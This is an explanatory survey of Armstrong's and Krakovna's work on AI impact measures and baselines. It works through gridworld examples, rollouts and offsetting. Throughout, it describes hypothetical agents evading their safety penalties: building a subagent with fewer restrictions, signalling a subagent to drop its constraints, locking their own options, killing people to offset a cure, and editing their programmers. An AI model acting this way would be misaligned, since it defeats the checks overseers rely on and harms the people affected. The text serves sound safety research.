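*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* uses a second grid to separate what the agent could do from what the agent and subagent could do together. The agent starts eight moves from a red button, and the ability to press it is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.430. The agent can reach the blue button in nine moves by a short corridor past the red button, or in 28 by a winding one. The penalty counts only gains in ability, so the agent has to stay at least eight moves from the red button, and it takes the winding route. The blue button is then worth 0.9²⁸, or 0.052.

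A subagent can take the short corridor. Ignoring the time needed to build the subagent, the blue button is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.387, and delegation is worthwhile if building takes fewer than 19 moves. When the subagent stands beside the red button, it could press the button in one move, so the ability to press it is worth 0.9 to the subagent. The agent is still at its starting square, eight moves away, so its own ability is still worth 0.430.

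Armstrong, in *Subagents and impact measures*, the series that contains these posts, includes an appendix with the general mathematics. For one auxiliary reward i, three quantities matter, each with the baseline value Vᵢ(s′) subtracted:

- E(actual): the amount of reward i that the two robots will in fact collect
- E(agent): the most that the agent could collect, given how the subagent's program responds to it
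- E(pair): the most that the two could collect if both of them pursued reward i

They always come in the same order:

E(actual) ≤ E(agent) ≤ E(pair)

The first inequality holds because the agent's actual behaviour is one of the options it could choose, and E(agent) is based on the best one. The second holds because two robots that are both free to pursue the reward can do anything that one free robot and one programmed robot can do. In the grid, with the subagent beside the red button and on its way to the blue one, the three values are −0.430, 0 and 0.470. The first is negative because nobody will press the red button, the second is zero because the agent's own ability is unchanged, and the third is positive because the two robots together could press the red button almost at once.

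If the measure penalizes losses of ability, as relative reachability does, the penalty is max(−E, 0), which gets smaller as E grows. E(pair) is at least as large as E(agent), so the pair's loss is never greater than the agent's. Designers who keep the agent's loss below 0.1 also keep the pair's loss below 0.1, even if they don't know there is a subagent.

A penalty on gains is max(E, 0), which grows with E. A limit on E(agent) then also limits E(actual) but not E(pair), which can be as large as the subagent can make it. The two robots may become as powerful as they like, provided they don't use that power to collect more of reward i than the limit allows.

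Attainable utility uses the absolute value of E, which equals the sum of the two penalties. The limit on losses therefore carries over to the pair, while the limit on gains becomes only a limit on what the pair does. Both results extend to any number of auxiliary rewards, because the measure adds the separate penalties with non-negative weights. The proof of these inequalities assumes only that the subagent's program is a fixed response to the agent's behaviour and that the agent does not control the baseline.

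Another of Armstrong's grids shows how the limit on losses holds. The agent is 15 moves from the red button, so its ability to reach it is worth 0.9¹⁵, or 0.206. The agent can build a subagent, but only one of them can have legs. If it gives its legs to a subagent that ignores orders, it can no longer reach the button, and the penalty is 0.206 for each time step. The subagent could press the button for the agent, but the button gives its reward only once, so the ability is worth nothing afterwards and the penalty returns. The agent avoids the penalty only if the subagent obeys it, because it can then still order the subagent to press the button. To avoid the penalty on gains, however, the agent needs a subagent that it does not fully control.

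An agent under attainable utility has to satisfy both requirements at once. Armstrong thinks this is quite feasible, and compares it to a person whose auxiliary reward is the amount of cash they carry. They can keep the cash low by spending it, and keep a bank card so they could always withdraw more. In the grid, an obedient subagent could stay near the red button and always take exactly as long to reach it as the agent would have taken in the baseline.

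### How attainable utility turns into twenty billion questions

Armstrong says that, for gains, attainable utility roughly becomes twenty billion questions. Before delegation, the agent must not become able to press the red button, but afterwards the only rule is that nobody may press it, which concerns facts in the world.

The new rule still restricts the subagent somewhat. Suppose the red button lies across the short corridor, so that a robot has to step on it to get past. As the subagent approaches the button, the agent could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting, so the value of its ability rises towards 1. The penalty rises with it, so the subagent has to take the long way round.

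A small change to the auxiliary reward shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the reward is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then cross the button by staying there one extra turn, because the reward is never given. The agent can't do this, because its penalty depends on the most reward it could collect, and moving closer to the button lets it collect the reward sooner, whatever it intends to do.

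What remains of attainable utility is much weaker than Armstrong and Levinstein's measure because it uses a few auxiliary rewards instead of billions of varied variables. Armstrong points out that a subagent could become very powerful before these rewards changed noticeably, and could then take complete control of them. In the teleporter corridor, attainable utility is reduced to a list containing only the red button, and that list let both robots use the teleporters freely.

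A much larger set of auxiliary rewards might help. Armstrong thought that a set rich enough to work in general would resemble twenty billion questions from the start, and would probably make the agent do nothing. Turner disputed this in the discussion of *Appendix*. He suggested using every reward that is a linear function of the pixels in the agent's camera, and claimed that this set would be very rich without resembling twenty billion questions. Neither supported his view with an experiment there.

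### Restricting one's own future

Armstrong came to see the subagent as one example of a more general fault. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower the penalty by removing its own options, for example by locking a joint, changing its own program or closing a door behind it. Each of these changes turns a rule against being able to do something into a rule against doing it.

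In the grid with the short corridor, the agent might be able to lock its legs so that it can't turn while walking. It could then go straight past the red button to the blue one without a subagent. Because it could never turn aside to press the red button, its measured ability would not rise, so it would avoid a penalty that counts only gains. If the measure also counted losses, locking its legs would incur a penalty of 0.430, because the agent would lose the ability it had at the start.

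A subagent allows much finer adjustments than a lock, because its program can specify how it will respond to each thing the agent might do. Armstrong's extreme case is an agent sealed in a box inside its own subagent. The subagent is programmed to obey certain orders from the agent, but the agent never gives them. In practice, the subagent is the original agent with fewer restrictions.

None of this reduces the penalty under a non-indexical measure with the fixed inaction baseline. A robot that locks its joints can do less, but it still receives the full penalty for every vase it breaks.

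### Armstrong's results by measure

Armstrong closes with a verdict on each of the three measures. With the fixed inaction baseline, they are:

| Measure | What the penalty counts | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does the subagent neutralize the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | changes in world variables | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | losses of ability | yes | no |
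| Attainable utility | gains and losses of ability | probably | mostly |

"Mostly" means the limit on gains largely disappears while the limit on losses holds. With the stepwise baseline, his answer in the last column would be "yes" for every measure.

His reason for the verdict on relative reachability changed. He first grouped it with twenty billion questions because its formula seemed to compare two states without reference to the agent. He later classed it as indexical because "reachable" means reachable by this agent. An agent still can't escape the penalty by delegating, because the measure penalizes only losses of reachability.

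A subagent would undermine part of relative reachability if that measure counted gains, and attainable utility would still work despite a subagent if it counted only losses. But the main purpose of attainable utility is to stop the agent from becoming more powerful, and a version that ignored gains would not do that. Armstrong therefore thinks that subagents damage the purpose of attainable utility much more than that of relative reachability, which was meant to ensure that the agent kept enough ability to reach many states.

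### Can the agent build the subagent without paying on the way?

The inequalities apply once a suitable subagent exists, but the agent must first build it. A half-finished robot that the agent could program for any purpose may itself count as a gain in ability, which is why the table entry for attainable utility is "probably". Armstrong described this as the part of his argument most open to criticism.

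His answer is for the agent to write the subagent's program as early as possible, wire it in so that it is hard to change, and attach the legs last. The two-line program makes the subagent do nothing until it sees that the agent is not pursuing the auxiliary reward, and then do as it likes, within the limits on actual behaviour. The measure is based on how much of the auxiliary reward the agent could collect if it tried. If it did try, the subagent would stand still, so the agent's ability is the same as it would be with no subagent.

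In more complicated settings, standing still may not be enough, because the agent has used up parts or has built the subagent in its own way. In Armstrong's general construction, the subagent makes up the difference. Suppose the baseline value is 0.729, and the subagent could hinder the agent until its ability was worth 0.6 or help it until it was worth 0.9. The subagent can promise that if the agent ever pursues the auxiliary reward, it will toss a weighted coin to decide whether to help, with a probability of 43%, or hinder. If the agent learns the result at once, its ability is worth 0.6 + 0.43 × 0.3 = 0.729. The coin and the numbers are added for illustration. Armstrong says only that some policy between the two extremes will match the baseline.

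Even with many auxiliary rewards, the subagent never has to match all of them at once. Each term in the measure depends on what would happen if the agent pursued that one reward. If the subagent can see which reward the agent is pursuing, it can have a separate response ready for each.

A commenter on the illustrated post objected that this definition is circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on which actions are best for the auxiliary reward, which in turn depends on the subagent's behaviour. Armstrong replied that the agent wrote the program and knows how the subagent will respond, and that the subagent could run the same calculation. The agent could also let the subagent read its mind. The commenter answered that mind-reading breaks the usual assumption that an agent is separate from its environment, so nobody can yet reason about it formally. In the simple grids, the subagent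 can rely on a cruder signal and get out of the way if the agent starts to walk towards the red button.

Flo, who summarized *Appendix* for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that the agent could build the subagent without a penalty. Weakening the agent would bring a large penalty unless the subagent could reverse it, and so would building a robot that was going to weaken the agent. Flo also suggested that, where agents can build subagents, most of an agent's ability might consist of the subagents it could still build. A specialist for one auxiliary goal might be easier to make than a general-purpose robot. An agent that used its parts on one powerful general robot would then lose the chance to build many specialists, and the measure would penalize that loss. Flo acknowledged that this argument depends on parts or time being scarce.

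Armstrong replied to the first doubt that the subagent has the same overall goal as the first agent, including the penalty, but that the penalty still refers only to the first agent. The subagent can therefore raise or lower the first agent's abilities as needed, without its own abilities counting towards the penalty.

Armstrong gives two arguments for the general case. The first is that nobody has proved such a subagent impossible, so a superintelligent agent will probably find a way to build one. This is weak evidence, because nobody has proved it possible either. The second is that building the subagent can incur some penalty and still be worthwhile. Almost any useful action changes the agent's abilities a little, so the penalty for building the subagent only has to be smaller than the penalty for doing the task directly.

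His illustrated post has an example. A one-way door in front of the blue button normally stops the agent from turning back to the red one. Without the door, the agent gets steadily closer to the red button on the last part of its walk and incurs a penalty for every step. A subagent could make the same walk while the agent stayed at the start without penalty. The agent's best plan can then be to build the subagent, even if doing so incurs some penalty.

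In the discussion of *Appendix*, Turner agreed that the agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. He thought it might be fixable, because it reminded him of the easier kind of wireheading (an agent tampering with its own reward), where the fault lies in a design choice. He also pointed out that Armstrong's example implicitly gives the agent extra actions, since it can make requests of the subagent and write any program into it, including one that responds to past events. Armstrong thought that the agent's power to manipulate anything in the neighbouring squares already covered these actions.

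Turner's main objection was that the argument assumes the agent gains by building the subagent, and he said he had a counterexample in mind. Armstrong replied that the agent needs to gain only on its total score, the task reward minus the penalty. Since the penalty is meant to hinder the agent, spending a few turns to remove it should usually be worthwhile.

Turner later proposed using the agent's own task as its only auxiliary goal. A subagent that held the agent's measured ability constant would then also hold back its ability to do the task, so the agent would have much less reason to build one. He still broadly agreed with Armstrong that the agent could get round the measure by restricting its own future actions, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do so.

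Attainable utility has since become a component of larger designs. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extended version, based on the agent's beliefs, in a proposal for agents that accept correction and shutdown. It ranks fourth of five components in a strict order of priority, after deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible and truthfulness, and before the task reward. If the extended version still counts only what one agent could achieve, Armstrong's argument applies to it too, and any protection against a subagent would have to come from the other four components.

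## Why does the protection fail when the baseline is taken afresh at each step?

With the fixed inaction baseline, an agent gains nothing under a non-indexical measure by handing its work to a subagent, because the baseline is a world in which the subagent never existed. The stepwise baseline is a world in which the agent took all its past actions except the last. If one of those earlier actions completed a subagent, the baseline includes the subagent and everything it has done so far. As long as the agent then does nothing, its penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. Rollouts can restore part of the penalty, but only if designers set them up in one particular way.

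### The penalty drops to zero

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* proves this for a world without chance events. Suppose the subagent exists by time t − 1 and the agent takes the null action, ∅, from then on.

1. The baseline s′ₜ is the state that follows sₜ₋₁ when the agent takes ∅.
2. The agent does take ∅, so sₜ = s′ₜ.
3. The penalty is d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = d(sₜ; sₜ) = 0, and the same holds at every later step.

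The proof uses only one fact about d, that a state does not differ from itself. This is true of attainable utility, relative reachability and twenty billion questions, so non-indexical measures fail here just as indexical ones do. The only restriction on how the subagent pursues the task is that the agent must always remain able to take the null action.

Suppose the dishwashing robot finishes building a helper at 1:00 and then stands still. At 1:10 the helper throws the kitchen table out of the window to reach a cupboard. The robot did nothing at its last step, so the table also goes out of the window in the stepwise baseline. The fixed inaction baseline has no helper, so the table is still in the kitchen.

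The agent can be penalised only for the steps it takes to build the subagent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how, under attainable utility, the agent can take those steps without penalty too. It again attaches the subagent's legs last, but the subagent's program is simpler than under the fixed baseline. The subagent does nothing for two turns, then does whatever the agent wants. Two turns of inaction are enough to avoid a penalty because the measure calculates the penalty one step ahead.

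Under a non-indexical measure, building may still disturb a few listed variables, but the subagent's later work costs nothing.

Chance events complicate the second line of the proof. If the measure draws the actual and baseline states separately, they can differ even when the agent took the null action in both. Armstrong notes that the penalty then mixes impact with the randomness of the environment. Suppose, with figures added here for illustration, that a flickering lamp is lit half the time. Two independent draws then differ half the time, so the expected penalty is 0.5 per step whatever anyone does. The draws differ in only 18% of steps if the lamp is lit 90% of the time, and never if it is always lit. The agent and its subagent therefore have a reason to make the world more predictable, but the measure still doesn't penalize them for ordinary damage.

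A measure that compares probabilities or expected values doesn't have this noise, because both distributions start from the same state sₜ₋₁ and the same null action, which makes them identical. The penalty for twenty billion questions therefore falls to exactly zero in a random world too.

### Projecting both states forward

A subagent is an extreme case of a delayed effect, the kind that rollouts are meant to catch. For any quantity V, Krakovna and colleagues define the rollout value of a state s as

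RV(s) = (1 − γ)(V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

Here s₀ is s itself, sₖ is the state that follows after k null actions, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty then compares RV(s) with RV(s′) instead of V(s) with V(s′). In a world without chance events the sum can be computed step by step:

RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γRV(s₁)

In the paper, this last formula has an extra factor of 1 − γ on the second term, which does not follow from the paper's definition.

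The paper's example is a vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. With γ at 0.9, let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. A vase that stays on its table has a rollout value of 1. A vase on the belt is whole now and at the next step, so its rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The agent receives a penalty of 0.81, which is 0.9², as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. In general, the penalty for lasting damage that begins after k steps is γᵏ times the full amount.

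Because of the discount, damage that begins 50 steps later incurs only about 0.5% of the full penalty. If designers discount the task reward at the same rate, the agent gains nothing by delaying both the task and the damage. But a subagent could finish the task early and delay only the damage.

The formula also adds up V over time before it compares the two futures, so an excess at one moment can hide a shortfall at another. Suppose ten lamps are lit in the baseline. A subagent lights nine extra lamps at the next step, puts out all the lamps one step later, and then relights the original ten. The first change contributes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the second −0.81 × 10 = −8.1, so the penalty is zero. Armstrong considers a stricter version that compares the two futures moment by moment before adding up the differences, so it counts both changes.

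None of this changes what happens once the subagent is running. If the agent takes the null action, the actual and baseline states are identical, and so are their projections. Rollouts can therefore detect the subagent only at the step that creates it.

### Does the agent pay at the moment of building?

In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna saw little point in studying the stepwise baseline without rollouts, since it misses all delayed effects, with or without a subagent. With rollouts, the measure compares the agent's last action followed by k null actions with k + 1 null actions, for every k. The subagent acts while the agent takes these null actions, so its effects can enter the comparison.

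In the teleporter corridor, however, the rollouts don't produce a penalty for building the subagent. Krakovna traced this to two features of the example: the auxiliary reward counts only the agent's own press of the red button, and the subagent goes only to the blue button. If the reward counted a press by anyone, and the subagent pressed the red button, the rollouts would include that press and the agent would incur a penalty for it when it built the subagent.

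She concluded that an agent can avoid the penalty only for subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, and that designers can choose rewards that any subagent would achieve. Her example was a reward for reaching any state except the one that existed before the subagent was created. If nothing else in the world moves, the projection without a subagent stays in that state forever, while any movement by a subagent changes it.

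Armstrong first replied that this would need a general definition of a subagent, a problem he thinks is unsolvable. Krakovna answered that the measure only has to recognize the starting state.

His other objection is more serious. As with the fixed baseline, building the subagent only has to incur a smaller penalty than doing the task some other way. Designers who want a useful agent will lower the weight on the penalty until the agent does something, and at that weight, building a subagent with very fine control over the auxiliary rewards may incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of being useful. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters, and said she had only wanted to show that building a subagent does not avoid the penalty.

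Her sample reward treats an agent's single step to the left the same as a subagent rebuilding a city, because both leave the starting state. To penalize greater damage more heavily, a measure needs many varied quantities. The long list in "twenty billion questions" is meant to provide them for non-indexical measures.

The experiments don't settle the dispute, because the gridworlds in which Krakovna and colleagues tested the stepwise baseline contain a sushi dish, a vase and a box, but no parts for building a second robot. The dispute is about definitions, and it depended on what the subagent can find out.

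### The signal that frees the subagent

The rollout policy is normally to repeat the null action, but Armstrong considered any rollout policy and wrote a program for the subagent that exploits that policy. While the agent follows the rollout policy, the subagent preserves whatever the measure will check. Once the agent departs from it, the subagent acts freely.

The projections assume that the agent follows the rollout policy, so the subagent behaves well in them and the penalty for building it is zero. In the real world, the agent immediately departs from the policy with a harmless signal, such as spinning on the spot. The subagent can then detect that it is not in the projected future and ignore the restrictions that applied there. Armstrong expected the penalty for the signal itself to be tiny.

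The subagent faces an extra difficulty under attainable utility. The agent's ability at a later moment is calculated as if the agent followed the rollout policy until then and switched to pursuing one of the auxiliary rewards. A subagent that can't yet tell which reward will be pursued has to stay ready to adjust the agent's ability to achieve every one of them. A non-indexical measure involves no such switch. The subagent only has to leave the listed variables alone in the projected future, so the trick should be easier to carry out.

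A reader called Gurkenglas found the flaw. The stepwise baseline compares spinning with the null action, as it does any other action. The subagent is freed if the agent spins and then waits, but stays restrained if the agent only waits. The two futures therefore differ by everything the subagent does once freed, and the measure penalizes the agent for that whole difference when it spins, even though spinning is itself only a harmless signal.

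*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* contains Armstrong's corrected, narrower argument, in which the escape works only if designers use different policies for the baseline and the rollouts. Suppose the baseline uses the null action, while the rollouts assume that the agent keeps driving along a road. After building the subagent, the agent stands still. The agent incurs no penalty, because the actual state equals the baseline, and the subagent can infer that the agent isn't following the rollout policy. The subagent therefore ends up with no restrictions.

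If the rollouts also use the null action, the signal disappears. The projections assume that the agent stands still, and it really does, so the subagent sees the same behaviour in the projected and real futures and cannot treat them differently. The same happens if the rollouts use whatever policy the agent really follows. Armstrong accepts that in both cases the stepwise baseline becomes, in effect, an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is created. A commenter objected that the stepwise baseline moves forward at every step and so matches an inaction baseline only at the first. Armstrong answered that the two stay equal here because the agent does nothing from then on.

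This narrows his general conclusion that subagents neutralize every measure with the stepwise baseline. The conclusion holds when the stepwise baseline has no rollouts, or when its rollouts follow a different policy from the baseline. With null-action rollouts, his results for the fixed inaction baseline apply instead, and a non-indexical measure still counts the subagent's effects.

The agent still has somewhat more control than under a true fixed baseline, because it chooses when the comparison starts. Anything it did before building the subagent is part of both futures being compared, so it no longer counts. The agent can therefore make preparations, be penalized once for each, and build the subagent when the subagent's work will differ least from what would have happened anyway.

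### What a non-indexical measure charges for a subagent

The exchange was about attainable utility. What follows for a non-indexical measure is an added inference from the same definitions.

Suppose the agent switches on a helper that breaks six greenhouse panes ten steps later. Each broken pane counts as 1, γ is 0.9, and nothing else on the list changes.

| Design | Charge when the agent switches the helper on | Charge after the panes break |
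|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, null-action rollouts | 2.09 | 0 |
| Stepwise, rollouts under a different policy | 0, if the helper behaves well in the projection | 0 |
| Fixed inaction baseline, no rollouts | 0 | 6 at every step |

Null-action rollouts penalise the agent once, in advance, for the damage it can foresee; without them, it never receives a penalty. The penalty with rollouts is 6 × 0.9¹⁰, or 2.09, whereas an agent that broke the panes itself would immediately receive the full penalty of 6.

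The penalty covers only the effects that the model used for the rollouts can predict. If that model predicts a 1% chance that the helper will wreck the greenhouse, the agent receives about 1% of the full penalty. If the helper then wrecks it, the agent receives no further penalty as long as it takes the null action. A penalty that compares the actual state with a fixed inaction baseline would count the damage when it occurred, whether or not the model had predicted it.

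The agent also has no reason to stop a helper that has started to do harm. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes the same fault in an agent working alone. In its example, a car travels at constant speed unless the agent acts, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along the road. When the agent accelerates at the start, the rollout shows the car hitting the pedestrian, so the agent is penalised whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for driving on.

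Stopping would probably add to the penalty, because it changes what would happen by default. If the pedestrian's life counts as 1 and the measure counts changes in both directions, accelerating adds 1, driving on adds nothing, and stopping adds another 1. The total penalty is then 1 for killing the pedestrian and 2 for sparing them. With the fixed inaction baseline, the default is a car that never left, so the agent has a reason to stop. The same problem arises with a subagent that has begun to break panes. The damage has become the default, so switching the subagent off counts as impact.

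An agent might also try to divide the work into steps so small that each looks harmless, for example by building a dormant helper and waking it later with an order. With null-action rollouts, this doesn't lower the bill. Write xₜ for the value of some variable on a fixed later date, as projected after the agent's t-th move on the assumption that it does nothing more. Then x₀ is the value if the agent had never acted. Leaving discounting and chance aside, the penalty for move t is |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|, and over n moves the total is

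|x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁| ≥ |xₙ − x₀|

If the agent stops after n moves, xₙ is the actual outcome. The agent therefore incurs a penalty at least once for the net change to each variable, however it divides the work. A dormant helper may incur no penalty, but the order that activates it does, because it changes the projection.

### The winding road

The same inequality shows that an agent's total penalty can be far larger than the net change it makes. Krakovna called this the "winding road" problem in her exchange with Armstrong. When an agent drives a car along a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash at the next bend. Every turn of the wheel therefore changes the projected future, and the measure can penalize each one even though the car never leaves the road.

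Suppose the road has 20 bends with a fence at each, and the measure counts broken fences. Before the agent sets off, the projection contains no broken fence. When it sets off, the projection changes to one in which the car goes through the fence at the first bend, which adds 1 to the penalty. Steering round that bend saves the first fence and puts the second in danger, so two facts change and the penalty rises by 2. It rises by 2 again at each of the next 18 bends. At the last bend it rises by 1, because the car then reaches its destination and no fence is in danger. The total penalty is 40 for a drive that breaks nothing. With the fixed inaction baseline, the fences add nothing to the penalty.

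If the agent builds a second robot to do the steering, the projection includes the steering from the start. It shows the car arriving with all 20 fences intact, so the penalty for the fences is zero. The second robot makes the same drive the agent would have made, but the penalty is 40 lower.

Krakovna made the general point that creating a subagent in effect switches the agent to an inaction baseline for the rest of the episode, which benefits the agent because that baseline doesn't penalize steering. She regarded the repeated penalties for steering as a general fault of inaction rollouts that still needed a fix. Under a non-indexical measure, a correction is therefore penalized if the agent makes it but not if the subagent does, even though no variable on the list refers to either of them. Foreseen damage by the subagent still incurs a penalty, though a discounted one, but the design gives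 the agent a constant reason to delegate.

A better default than the null action would reduce the repeated penalties. In the discussion of Vika's post, Alex Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and using that in place of inaction. Such a policy might keep the car in its lane. By Armstrong's corrected argument, designers would have to use the new policy for both the baseline and the rollouts. If they changed only the rollouts, the agent could free its subagent by standing still.

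Gurkenglas suggested using the previous state itself as the baseline, as if no time passed when the agent did nothing. Armstrong replied that this spoils the comparison for rewards that fluctuate with time, and that it wouldn't prevent the agent from building a subagent. With a non-indexical measure, this baseline would at least count what the subagent did at each step, because any change from one moment to the next would count. But it would also count changes caused by people and the weather, which would give the agent a reason to keep the world from changing.

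### Paying to lose an option

While Krakovna was writing about baselines, Armstrong returned to agents that lower their penalty by removing their own options. Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, or time-inconsistent: its current preferences conflict with its later ones, so it would give something up to restrict its future choices. The usual objection is that it can lose reward to its environment and get nothing in return.

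In his example, a robot under attainable utility wants to reach a blue button, and its one auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button to the south. The robot starts seven moves from the red button. A direct route reaches the blue button in eight moves but passes within three moves of the red one. A detour takes 46 moves and takes the robot as far as 30 moves from the red button. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized each time a move changes how quickly it could reach the red button.

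The robot now has a third choice. Before it sets off, it can block itself from moving south for more than 30 turns, which takes no time. This delays any visit to the red button, and the robot is penalized once for that loss of ability. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because throughout the walk the block alone determines how soon it could reach the red one.

With a discount of 0.9, a blue button worth 2, a red button worth 1 and a block of 40 turns, Armstrong's formulas give these results:

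| Plan | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block, then direct route | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The robot does best by disabling itself first. This block changes only what the robot could have done, which is what attainable utility measures, and not what it would have done, since it was never going to visit the red button. Armstrong presents the block as better than both routes in general, but this depends on the discount. At 0.99, a block of more than 30 turns lowers the robot's score by at least 0.22, while walking past the red button lowers it by 0.08.

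The argument covers the stepwise, inaction and initial-state baselines, though its current title names only the last two. Armstrong linked to it in a comment on Vika's post to show that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, and the web address he gave names only the stepwise baseline. The text works through the stepwise case in detail, then adds a short argument for the other two. Under those baselines, the comparison robot never leaves its starting square. The real robot is penalised whenever it is not exactly seven moves from the red button, so it would gain from any easily built device that stopped it from getting there in under seven turns.

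Changing the baseline doesn't remove the fault, which Armstrong located in the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the actions available to the agent, so an agent that can reduce its options can reduce the penalty. If the deviation measure doesn't depend on the agent's options, the penalty is a function of the current state with either of the fixed baselines, and of the current and previous states with the stepwise baseline. In both cases it is an ordinary reward function, and the goals of an agent that maximizes an ordinary reward function don't conflict with those of its later self.

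By this argument, non-indexical measures avoid dynamic inconsistency, even with the stepwise baseline and null-action rollouts, which follow a fixed course of inaction instead of searching for the agent's best policy. For example, a robot that blocks itself from going south does not change the air pressure over Dhaka.

Armstrong cautions that consistency does not guarantee that an agent will leave its own abilities alone. A designer could say that the robot has entered a state in which going south has no effect, rather than that it has lost the action "go south". The set of actions then never changes, so attainable utility also counts as consistent, although the robot behaves exactly as before. The relabelling makes no difference to a non-indexical measure, because the penalty doesn't depend on the agent's abilities under either description.

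An agent under a non-indexical stepwise measure may still restrict its own later actions on the winding road. It could install automatic steering before it sets off and never touch the wheel, which would save it the same 40 as a second robot would. Its later self would not object, since the car arrives and the fences stay standing. But the agent would have given up control of the car, and if the automatic steering later headed for a pedestrian, taking back the wheel would count as impact.

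## Can the agent cancel its effects or stop the world from changing?

With the fixed inaction baseline, an agent can lower its penalty in both ways. The penalty falls whenever a listed variable moves back towards the value it would have had without the agent. An agent that cleans up its own spill therefore lowers its penalty, and so does one that undoes the benefit people wanted from its task. Gridworld experiments have produced both faults, but only with indexical measures, so the claim that twenty billion questions shares them rests on argument rather than experiment.

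### A cure for cancer and the yearly death count

An agent can't use subagents to get round the fixed inaction baseline, because nothing the agent does can alter it. For the same reason, the baseline never includes the agent's successes. If an AI cures cancer, the baseline is still a world without the cure, so every life the cure saves counts as a difference. In a standard example of offsetting, the AI then kills enough people to keep the yearly death count where it would have been without the cure.

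Four variables are enough to show the incentive. The figures are illustrative and are in millions for the first year. The penalty is the sum of the differences from the baseline.

| Variable | AI idle (baseline) | Cure only | Cure, then killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths from other causes | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| All deaths | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Growth in population | 70 | 80 | 70 |
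| Penalty | 0 | 30 | 20 |

The killings add 10 to the penalty through deaths from other causes and remove 20 through the last two variables. Adding demand for housing, food and pensions to the list would make the killings lower the penalty further, because that demand depends on the total number of deaths. Adding variables that record who died, and of what, would have the opposite effect.

If the penalty is the largest single difference instead of the sum, it is 10 with or without the killings. Offsetting then neither lowers nor raises the penalty, because the fall in cancer deaths already sets it at 10 and any other change of up to 10 adds nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein's published formula compares whole cells, so if the cure itself is on the list, no cell is possible both with and without the AI, and restoring the death count doesn't change that. The incentive to offset returns if the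 list is coarse enough for the AI to restore everything on it.

An agent can have a reason to cancel its effects because a penalty on distance from the default outcome is the same for saving a vase that was about to break as for breaking one. *Worrying about the Vase*, a post about an alternative measure called whitelisting, quotes Krakovna's description of an agent that is rewarded for saving the vase, collects the reward, and then breaks the vase anyway.

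### Freezing the world and steering it

Interference, in which an agent stops people or natural processes from changing the world, takes a different form under each baseline. In a second made-up example, 40 households in a village own a car when an AI starts work on a better battery. If the AI had stayed idle, 60 would own one by the end of the year. The new battery makes cars cheaper, so the number rises to 75 if the AI leaves people alone.

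| What the AI does | Households with a car | Penalty, starting-state baseline | Penalty, fixed inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 75 | 35 | 15 |
| Stops all purchases | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Steers 15 households out of buying | 60 | 20 | 0 |

With the starting-state baseline, the AI does best by stopping the village from changing, and would have a reason to do so even if it had never touched a battery. The fixed inaction baseline removes that reason but leaves a narrower one, to make people act as they would have if the AI had been idle. This is both interference and offsetting, because the AI cancels an effect that it has through other people's choices. An extreme case is an AI that edits its own programmers so that they behave as if it had taken the null action on receiving its task.

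The AI has similar incentives with weather. With the starting-state baseline, it has a reason to hold the air still. With the fixed inaction baseline, it has a reason to return the weather to the course it would have taken, because the AI's own fans and motors have already changed it. It might build a weather-control system, or spread across other galaxies to keep everything there close to its default. A measure that compares probabilities estimated in advance mostly avoids this problem, as it does with hurricanes. But the village's reaction to a cheap battery is predictable, so comparing probabilities doesn't remove the AI's reason to steer it.

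In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna gave a definition of interference that she and her co-authors had worked out for a later paper. Under this definition, an impact measure avoids interference if doing nothing is the best policy for an agent with no task. The fixed inaction baseline meets this condition in any world without chance events, whatever the deviation measure, because an idle agent's world matches the baseline exactly and so its penalty is zero, the lowest possible. The definition doesn't cover the battery case, where the agent has a task and starts to steer people only after it has changed something.

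Chance events distort the measure if it samples the actual and baseline worlds independently, as with the flickering lamp. In Krakovna's example, a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating some sushi. If the agent does nothing, there is an 18% chance that the sushi is eaten in one world but not the other. Hiding the sushi lowers that chance to 10%, so even an agent with no task has a reason to interfere.

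A measure that compares expected values gets this case right, with a penalty of 0 for doing nothing and 0.1 for hiding the sushi. But it can miss a swap. If the agent locked the person out and threw the sushi away itself one time in ten, the expected value of the variable "sushi gone" would stay the same. Krakovna suggested fixing the random seed so that the same chance events occur in both worlds, but she called this unsatisfying because the real world, unlike a simulation, has no seed.

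### The sushi belt and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested for both faults in later revisions of their 2018 paper. They combined the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, which is a cruder measure of how hard it is for the agent to get back to the baseline state. They also varied whether the measure counted only losses or all changes, and whether it discounted for delay or depended only on whether the agent could reach a state, however many steps that took. These choices gave eight versions, each with three baselines.

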